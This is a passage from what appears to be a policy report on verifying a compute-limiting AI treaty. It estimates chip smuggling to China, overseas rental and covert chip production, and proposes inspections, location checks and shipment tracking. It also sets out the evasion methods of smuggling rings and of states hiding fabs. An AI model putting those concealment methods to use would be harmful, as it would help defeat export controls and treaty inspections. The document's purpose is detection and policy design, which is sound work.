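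These deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft's estimates are 12 days for 1,000 H100e and 117 days for 100, assuming faster training than the 35% utilization used above. Clusters between the steps have more room to finish before the deadline. One with 900 H100e would need only 13 days, but inspectors would have until day 100 to find it.

After inspectors first count the chips, seals and cameras make it easier to keep the count accurate. Inspectors need to recount the chips in a sealed rack only if someone has broken the seal. Cameras at the exits let them concentrate on what leaves the building. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing every camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is recorded, and using cryptographically authenticated cameras, so that a site cannot substitute a recording. Scher and colleagues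 propose moving clusters below 1,000 H100e into fewer, larger facilities, which would leave fewer exits to watch.

An amnesty for late declarations could recover some of the chips that the baseline missed. Governments and private owners have little reason to admit to hidden chips if doing so brings the same penalty as being caught. The amnesty would need a fixed end date, because otherwise a state could safely withhold chips and declare them only when inspectors came close. Late declarations would also help inspectors find other hidden stocks, because each one would expose a reseller, a warehouse or a set of false records.

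## Estimating what can be smuggled or rented abroad

A state that cannot hold back enough of its own chips can buy more in secret. The best evidence on how many it could get this way comes from American export controls, which forbid the sale of advanced AI chips to China without a license. The United States introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Since then, prosecutors, journalists and researchers have tried to find out how many chips reached China anyway.

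### How many smuggled chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with yearly medians of about 159,000 in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the median total because the distributions are skewed. At the top of the 90% interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

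Smugglers moved an average of about 1,300 H100 equivalents a day in 2025. A verifier enforcing a 10^24 FLOP limit could tolerate fewer hidden chips than that in total if it needed a month to find hidden sites. But the smuggled chips went to many separate buyers, so no single project had them all.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI made one estimate at each end. For the supply-chain estimate, it added up the diversions that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that total. Epoch AI then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases.

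The result depends mostly on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected. Epoch AI assumes a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of about 25% (a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%). If 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips really reached China, total smuggling would be 520,000 H100e at a 25% detection rate, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. The median draws on studies of tax evasion, of which authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, of which they detect about 33%. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier deals.

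The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and vendors can look for customers fairly openly. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors, probably 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one sold, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 a year. It then added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports.

The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the resale method 700,000. Epoch AI blended the two, giving more weight to diversion. The blended estimate has a narrower interval, which is justified only if the two methods have different sources of error.

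Two earlier estimates came out somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call those data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a further 312,000 H100e for 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

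| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips, about 103,000 H100e | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e, taken from CNAS | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Part of the gap comes from how the estimates convert chips into H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as a full H100, whereas CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

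The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. All three also rest on the same few cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until the Supermicro charges became public, and that one case raised it by 30%. Discovering another ring of the same size would presumably raise all three.

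### How the smugglers worked

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia order servers, with false documents that named it as the end user. A logistics firm there repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

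The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the case, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100e. In a single cluster, those chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in eleven days.

The prosecutors also describe how the group deceived inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance staff visited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and that the real machines had already left. In December the Department of Commerce sent an inspector. Before the visit, security cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels. Sun then answered the inspector's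 questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would have exposed the replicas. Examining the buyer's business would have too, because prosecutors say it could not store or use so many servers.

The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), more than two years before the charges. American officials had suspicions earlier, and Epoch AI notes that they put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public. Even so, the servers that left in spring 2025 could have run for about seven months before the December inspection. If one project had held all 29,000 H100e, it could have performed about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, nearly half the compute used to train Grok 3.

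Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is a different kind of intermediary because it has real data centers. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. If all 50,000 missing chips went to China, they would add about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate allows for anything from none to all of them. The evidence comes from investigative reporting. C4ADS traced the company's ownership and found several ultimate owners who may have ties to China. A company like this is harder to expose than a warehouse of replicas, because most of the chips it bought are where they should be.

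In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries, which Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) identifies as Malaysia and Singapore. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government. If that is right, the case is closer than most smuggling cases to a state cheating on a treaty.

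The smaller cases are similar. Prosecutors say that a real-estate company in Florida that had never completed a deal posed as the buyer, and that Nvidia's markings were replaced at a Texas warehouse with the label of a brand that did not exist. Fortune reported four arrests in November 2025 over chips that allegedly went from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

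Courts have confirmed only a small part of this.

| Case | Alleged size | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion, about 141,000 H100e | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang at large |
| Megaspeed | up to 50,000 chips, about 111,000 H100e | press investigations and US scrutiny |
| Greg Lui | more than $300 million | arrested and indicted |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | plea agreement |
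| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 chips | two people arrested on a complaint |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers | nine people indicted |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls, and must help prosecutors if they ask. Liaw is due in court in May 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but the $2.5 billion figure still comes from prosecutors, who have specifically traced only $510 million worth to China. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* values the chips in the ALX case at tens of millions of dollars.

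Public records alone reveal very little of the trade. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. They bought the chips through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the prices in the Supermicro case, together these come to fewer than 1,000 H100e, or roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. A verifier with no informants, company records or police powers would probably see a similarly small share.

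### Renting chips in another country

A state can use chips without importing them by renting time on a machine in another country, sending its program and data over the internet, and downloading the trained model when the run finishes. Customs officers cannot stop this because only data crosses the border.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes one such deal. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, wanted chips that Nvidia could not sell to it. An American server maker, Aivres, sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million, after finding INF Tech as the customer. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. The racks, with 2,304 Blackwell chips, were running in Jakarta by October 2025. They provide about 5,800 H100e, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in six days and 10^25 in two months.

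ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100e abroad by renting, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips, and more than it found for any other source of Chinese compute. Projects in Southeast Asia contribute the most. The rental estimate is also ChinaTalk's least certain, because nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the large American ones declined to say. Epoch AI leaves rented compute out of its smuggling estimate.

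The delay in communicating with a distant data center probably doesn't prevent a developer from using rented chips there for large training runs. The chips in one building exchange data with each other, and a developer in Shanghai only has to send instructions and collect results. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for such runs because of the delay, though a reader objected that it should not prevent training. Chinese companies use data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train models, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Distance matters more when the rented chips are scattered among many sites.

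Until recently American rules covered ownership but not use. Since November 2023 a Chinese-headquartered company has needed a license to receive advanced chips even at an address outside China, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains, but it did not need one to rent them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close the gap. BIS (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, presents it as a way to stop companies from evading the controls through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

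- Exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of compute.
- Data centers that are networked to work as one count together.
- Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.
- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

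The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. INF Tech's deal was nearly eight times larger. But 750 H100s at 35% utilization reach 10^24 FLOP in about six weeks, so a limit that suits export control would be far too loose for the strictest draft treaties. A customer could also rent less than the limit from each of several companies with unconnected data centers.

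A treaty that counted only the chips on each state's own territory would miss compute that a state rented abroad. The chips would be where their owner declared them, and the owner might not know what the customer was doing. Inspectors would have access to the site if the host country had signed, but otherwise neither the chips nor the job would be subject to any check. A treaty would therefore need to count large amounts of compute by user as well as by location, and bar chip producers from supplying countries that refused to report their large customers. ChinaTalk has proposed a similar rule for the United States, requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

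If a state secretly rents compute abroad, the cloud provider has the contract, payment records and a log of use, and can cut off access in the middle of a run. A front company can hide who the customer is, but probably not that somebody is running thousands of chips at full capacity for weeks.

### From export controls to a treaty

Smuggling should be harder under a treaty than it has been under export controls. Until November, a shipment to Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no American license, so smugglers could get chips out of the United States with valid papers by declaring a false destination. Under a treaty, every producer would report its sales, and each buyer would have to account for its chips. China, where reselling smuggled chips is legal, would have to make it a crime.

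More governments would also be looking for smuggled chips under an agreement. CNAS reports that the American budget for enforcing export controls was about $55 million a year, while three reported smuggling deals had probably earned their organizers about $140 million. The Straits Times also mentions reports that the Department of Commerce deliberately ignored smuggling. Past smuggling therefore took place under weak enforcement, and a serious effort might stop most of it.

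However, the buyers in these cases were mostly companies that wanted thousands of recent chips quickly, at a price that still made commercial sense. A government could pay far more and wait far longer. Smuggled chips sell in China for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At double the price in the Supermicro case, 10,000 H100e would cost about $350 million, not much more than the alleged value of the servers in the Lui case. Spread over two years, 10,000 H100s is about 100 a week. In 2024 a Chinese vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, so one such order every two or three weeks would be enough. A government also controls its own customs service and police, which removes the risk of discovery at the receiving end.

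A cheating state controls much less of what happens abroad than at home. Smuggling requires suppliers, brokers, shippers and front companies in other countries, who work for money and can be arrested or bribed to talk. A state that diverts its own chips at home can rely on a few loyal officials, so investigators have fewer people to recruit as informants.

Nobody has good evidence on how these effects balance. A treaty that cut the 2025 flow by 90% would still let through about 48,000 H100e a year, and one that cut it by 99% would let through about 4,800. Running for a year, 4,800 H100e could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fifty times the strictest proposed limit but about an eighth of the compute used to train Grok 3. It seems reasonable to plan for a determined state smuggling in a few thousand H100e a year once a treaty is working, though tens of thousands would not be surprising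 in the first year. The chips smuggled before the treaty began are likely to be the larger problem.

It is unclear whether smuggling is rising or falling in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, which should make smuggling those chips less profitable. Epoch AI says the recent arrests may also have reduced smuggling. The new limits on renting could increase it again, because Chinese companies that lose their data centers in Malaysia will want compute from elsewhere.

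### Location checks and shipment tracking

CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The usual method measures how long the chip takes to answer a server. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometers away. A chip that is supposed to be in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, should answer a Singapore server almost at once. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip signs its answer with a secret key to stop another machine from replying in its place, but a state might be able to fake the signed answer.

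The check would have made the Supermicro scheme much harder, because a replica cannot respond to it. But stored servers are switched off and cannot respond either, and the buyer claimed to be storing them. A location rule therefore needs a deadline for every chip's first report and for each later one. Inspectors could then list the serial numbers of chips that missed a deadline, along with the last company responsible for each. CNAS proposes making regular reports a condition of importing chips. Chips already smuggled would never report, but they could not be passed off as chips at a declared site.

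Shipment tracking covers the time before a chip is installed. CNAS suggests that companies notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. Each chip would then always have a named holder who would have to produce it on request. A dishonest holder could still lie, but inspectors could check its report against the next holder's report, the power supply at its data center and what they found on a surprise visit. In the Supermicro case, the front company would have been listed as the holder of $2.5 billion worth of servers that it had no place to run.

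CNAS also wants rewards for informants, modeled on a Securities and Exchange Commission program that has brought in between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Smuggling is unusually vulnerable to informants because it needs so many outsiders. Informants could also expose rented compute, which location checks cannot do. Such checks would have correctly shown that INF Tech's chips were in Jakarta.

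## Estimating what a hidden chip factory could make

A state that makes its own AI chips in an undeclared factory needs no foreign brokers, and no seller abroad has a record of the chips. But it needs machines and materials that only a few companies in the world can supply, and it may wait years for its first chip.

### What an AI chip needs

The part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic is the logic die, a piece of silicon up to about three centimeters across. Factories print dies side by side on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimeters wide, and then cut them apart. A finished chip combines one or more logic dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. To make it, a state needs:

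- lithography machines, which print circuits with light, and many other machines to etch, coat, clean and inspect wafers;
- blank wafers, gases and chemicals;
- HBM, which is itself a stack of memory dies;
- advanced packaging, which joins the dies to the memory with thousands of tiny wires;
- engineers and technicians, whose skill takes years to acquire, as IAPS, a policy research institute, points out.

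McGuire (2025) told Congress that machines account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced plant. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but a state can make advanced chips without them. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines to make 7-nanometer chips, a generation that TSMC introduced in 2018. It exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that one ASML model that China could still import in 2025 is good enough for this.

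HBM is scarcer, because Chinese firms are only starting to make it. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not on lithography machines or orders from TSMC. Chinese chip designers are also short of logic dies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem than chip design. But the Chinese government can move its own order to the front of SMIC's queue, whereas no Chinese firm yet makes HBM in volume.

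### The output of a small plant

Two limits determine how many chips a plant can make in a year:

chips allowed by logic = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

chips allowed by memory = memory stacks per year ÷ stacks per chip

Yield is the share of dies that work. Output is the smaller of the two results, minus whatever packaging spoils.

A plant that processes 1,000 wafers a month would have less than 2% of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. This example assumes the plant makes either Huawei's Ascend 910C or its newer Ascend 950. Both chips have two logic dies, each about 665 square millimeters in the 910C and about 400 in the 950.

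| Step | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Dies per wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 20% | 38% |
| Working dies | 192,000 | 652,000 |
| Chips | 96,000 | 326,000 |
| H100e per chip | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H100e per year | 77,000 | 163,000 |

The 20% yield comes from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, which cites reports that as many as 80% of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips were faulty. The reports are a few years old, so SMIC has probably improved. The 38% is calculated from the 20%. Defects occur evenly across a wafer, so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger, and a process that yields 20% with the larger die should yield about 38% with the smaller one. The smaller die would let the same plant make twice as much compute.

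These totals use rated speeds. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, the plant's 96,000 chips would perform like about 58,000 H100s.

Limited memory supply would probably cut the total much further. By Patel and colleagues' figures, a 910C needs about eight stacks of HBM, so 96,000 chips would need 768,000 stacks. That is more than a third of the roughly 2 million stacks they expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce in 2026. If a secret plant could take a tenth of CXMT's output unnoticed, it could finish 25,000 chips a year, or about 20,000 H100e. If the state could find somewhere to run them, these chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, half the compute used to train Grok 3.

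A state can partly avoid this limit by using slower memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR, the more common version of the Ascend 950, uses memory similar to that in laptops and phones, with half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for leading language models, but a covert project might accept slower training if it couldn't get chips otherwise. The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It suggests recognizing AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity. That test might miss the 950PR, so inspectors would also have to look for the large arithmetic dies.

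### What China makes openly

A hidden plant is unlikely to make more chips than a state's open industry, so China's declared output is a useful upper reference. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend chip output vary fourfold. McGuire reports that the US Department of Commerce put China's total at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

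Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, or 880,000 H100e. Its breakdown shows how much of this total still depends on foreign memory. The H100e column uses the same values per chip as the example above.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, slower than HBM | 375,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM, HBM smuggled in 2025 | 344,000 |
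| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

About 44% of the compute depends on foreign memory, and chips with Chinese HBM supply only about 14%. Even 14% may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that for HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips work, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes CXMT's quantities as small.

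Other forecasts for 2026 are lower. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate equal to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100e at about 2.5 H100s each. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make at most 300,000 chips if it had to rely on CXMT's HBM. The range for China's output is therefore roughly 150,000 to 900,000 H100e, depending mainly on how much foreign and slower memory Huawei uses.

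The memory shortage will not help verifiers for long. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then, a secret plant could probably divert enough HBM stacks without taking a noticeable share of the supply.

### Parts from foreign factories

Much of what looks like Chinese production came from abroad. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got around TSMC's customer checks by ordering through other Chinese companies and obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies. That is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, or nearly 1.2 million H100e. The small plant in the example would take 15 years to make that many. McGuire suspects that TSMC made most, and possibly all, of the dies in the 910B and 910C. If so, the 2025 totals are weak evidence of what SMIC can do.

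China obtained memory the same way, much of it legally. The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, enough for almost 900,000 Huawei 910Cs. Later, other suppliers sent China non-working chips that carried HBM.

A state could stockpile dies and memory stacks before a treaty takes effect, declare every finished chip it owns, and later assemble the stockpiled parts into more chips. It would need only a secret packaging line, and an initial count limited to finished chips would not include the stockpile. Inspectors would therefore have to count dies and memory stacks too, using records from TSMC and the memory makers.

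### How long it takes

Huawei's own plants are the closest comparison for how long a new factory takes. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking machines in 2022, but by 2024 its network of plants was the world's fourth-largest buyer and spent $7.3 billion on foreign machines (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole*). In September 2025, after three years of state support and foreign equipment, Huawei still relied on SMIC for all its high-volume production.

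Production is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes. A new secret plant would probably need three to five years to deliver its first chips, and longer if it had to wait for domestically made machines.

Converting an older plant would be faster, because the building, the clean rooms and some of the machines are already there. The state would still have to add equipment and get a difficult process working. One to three years is a reasonable guess for the conversion, though no well-documented case exists to check it against.

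Taking unreported chips from a declared plant is the fastest method, because the plant already works and the delay is at most one production cycle. The plant may also have enough spare capacity. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). If its advanced lines were equally busy and could process 60,000 wafers a month, their idle capacity would be about 3,800 wafers a month, nearly four times the capacity of the plant in the example.

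A state could also understate the yield of a declared plant. On a line that puts 1,000 wafers a month through the 910C process, each percentage point of yield adds 9,600 dies a year, or about 3,800 H100e. If the state reported a 20% yield when the line achieved 25%, it could set aside enough dies for 19,000 H100e a year without processing extra wafers.

| Method | Time to first chips | Yearly output | Best evidence |
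|---|---|---|---|
| New plant, 1,000 wafers a month | 3 to 5 years | 20,000 H100e with a tenth of CXMT's expected 2026 HBM; 77,000 with enough memory | machine purchases, recruitment, construction |
| Converted older plant of the same size | 1 to 3 years | the same | new machines, changed chemical orders |
| Unreported output from a declared plant | up to 8 months | 19,000 H100e per 1,000 wafers a month if yield is 5 points above the report | wafer counts, test records, scrapped dies, memory stacks |

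Unreported output is the most worrying of the three under a treaty that lets chip production continue, because it is quick and needs no new building. It is also the easiest to inspect for. Inspectors could count the wafers entering the plant, keep test results for every die and watch the plant destroy the faulty ones. They could then compare the number of working dies with the number of finished chips, and repeat the comparison at the memory plant.

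### What a secret plant would leave to find

Chipmaking machines are the easiest input to trace, because few companies make them and they need regular servicing. Patel and colleagues argued in 2024 that if the United States blocked both sales and servicing, existing Chinese plants would be badly handicapped within six months, if they could run at all. AEI, an American think tank, wants governments to restrict servicing of the DUV machines already in China. Under a treaty, a foreign technician's visit to an unfamiliar address would be a strong clue that a hidden factory was there.

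Buyers of chipmaking machines already have ways to hide where the machines are used. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC plants connected by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was under American restrictions, and the other could import machines for older processes. Pengjin, an unrestricted startup, was building across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced chips. A company can also have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them later. The researchers found these arrangements using corporate records and satellite images, which show who owns a building and where it is but not what happens inside. Inspectors would need to treat neighboring plants as one site and check each machine by serial number.

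China is also becoming less dependent on foreign machines. American Affairs published a forecast that by 2028 every new Chinese plant could run with half its equipment made in China. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) reports plans for about five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. These are far behind ASML's, and JP Morgan's analysts doubt that they are ready for mass production, but a covert plant could use worse machines than a commercial one. If each wafer needs about 35 exposures on such a machine, making 1,000 wafers a month takes roughly 50 exposures an hour around the clock. One good commercial machine can do that, and a few poor ones might. Inspectors would have to start tracking Chinese-made machines while there are still few of them.

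Power use and chemical purchases are weaker evidence. A plant this small would probably draw only a few megawatts, like many ordinary factories. Running the 96,000 chips it made in a year would take something like 100 megawatts, so using the chips would be harder to hide than making them. A few Japanese companies dominate the market for the most advanced light-sensitive coatings, and their sales records could reveal an unexplained buyer. But a state could stockpile some chemicals or divert them from a declared plant.

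If a chip takes eight months to make, a plant that starts 1,000 wafers a month has about 8,000 unfinished wafers at any time. An inspector who got inside would find them, and they would be hard to explain.

### Two secret projects that came to light

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is a real-world test of how well a state can keep such work secret. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

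The report's central claims come from two unnamed people, and the Chinese government did not comment. Reuters also found evidence that is easier to check, including patents on EUV light sources from a team led by a former ASML scientist, a research institute's online offer of "uncapped" salaries, and auction listings for old ASML equipment. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer and now an analyst, had no doubt that the project was technically feasible. The report is probably right about the prototype, though nobody outside the project has publicly confirmed how well it works.

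Recruits worked under false names with false identity cards, and intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying parts. Huawei kept its chip teams apart, and many of their members slept on site during the week. These measures helped a national effort involving thousands of engineers keep its prototype out of the press until December 2025, most of a year after it was completed. That was still at least two years before the government hoped to have its first chips, so a verifier that learned of a secret plant at the same stage would have time to act. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about the project even earlier.

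A 7-nanometer plant using existing machines would need far fewer people, so it would have fewer possible informants and might keep its secret better, as the company behind the home-made DUV machines did. That company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, was founded in August 2023 with registered capital of about $1 billion. It has no website and has published nothing about its work. The press identified it only in July 2026, when, according to Potkin's source, mass production had already begun. Public records had contained clues before then, since Aishengna shared an address with a known lithography startup and had two state-owned shareholders.

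## Counting consumer graphics cards, older chips and supercomputers

A cheating state may also own hardware that an agreement does not count. A register of AI chips would start with recent products from Nvidia, Huawei and a few other designers, because developers do nearly all their training on them. But AI computation is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, which almost any processor can do at some speed. A state could use gaming graphics cards, ordinary server processors (CPUs), FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), AI chips that data centers have retired, and national supercomputers.

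### Speed, memory and power

The table compares peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The LX2 is the processor in LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that Dongarra (2026) describes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*. The other figures are Nvidia's ratings.

| Chip | H100e | Fast memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 450 GB/s | 0.7 kW |
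| A100, from 2020 | 0.32 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 300 GB/s | 1.3 kW |
| V100, from 2017 | 0.13 | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 150 GB/s | 2.4 kW |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 0.33 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 32 GB/s | 1.4 kW |
| LX2 | 0.24 | 32 GB | 4 TB/s | about 100 GB/s | 2.8 kW |

The A100 compares well with the H100. It needs almost twice as much electricity for the same rated computation, but each chip has as much memory.

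Ordinary CPUs do far worse. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) compares two of the best CPUs from 2025 with Nvidia's B300, which draws two to three times as much power as either CPU and costs almost five times as much. The B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Judging by core count and clock speed, it would take at least 25 copies of the 96-core AMD chip in the comparison to match one H100, and 25 cost as much as five B300s. CPUs with built-in matrix units, such as the LX2 and some recent Intel server chips, are much faster.

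FPGAs are no better. Intel's Stratix 10 NX, an FPGA designed for AI, is rated at 143 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.07 H100e, and engineers have to configure its circuits for each task. FPGAs can be useful for running a small, fixed model, but no well-known language model was trained on them.

### Why a gaming card is worth less than its rating

Three RTX 4090s have about the same rated performance as one H100. At the 2022 launch price they cost about $4,800 together, compared with about $25,000 for the H100. They run the same Nvidia software, so moving a program across takes little work. Their memory also looks adequate, because together they hold 72 GB and read it almost as fast as an H100 reads its 80 GB.

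But the memory comes in three separate pieces. In Rahman's model of training, a cluster of 16 H100s has room for a model of about 91 billion parameters (weights), or roughly 14 GB per billion. At that rate, one 4090 can train a model of about 1.7 billion parameters on its own. A developer has to split anything larger across several cards, which must then exchange intermediate results throughout the run. A 4090 sends data to its neighbors 14 times more slowly than an H100 does, and it could perform 10 trillion operations in the time it takes to send one gigabyte.

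Good measurements of large clusters of gaming cards are scarce, so the size of the penalty is a guess. If such a cluster reached 10% of its peak speed, instead of the 35% assumed for H100s, 30,000 cards rated at 10,000 H100e would do the work of about 2,900 H100s. The penalty would be smaller for a small model. Workshops in China have sold 4090s rebuilt with 48 GB of memory, which halves the number of pieces a model must be split into.

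### How many cards and old chips there are

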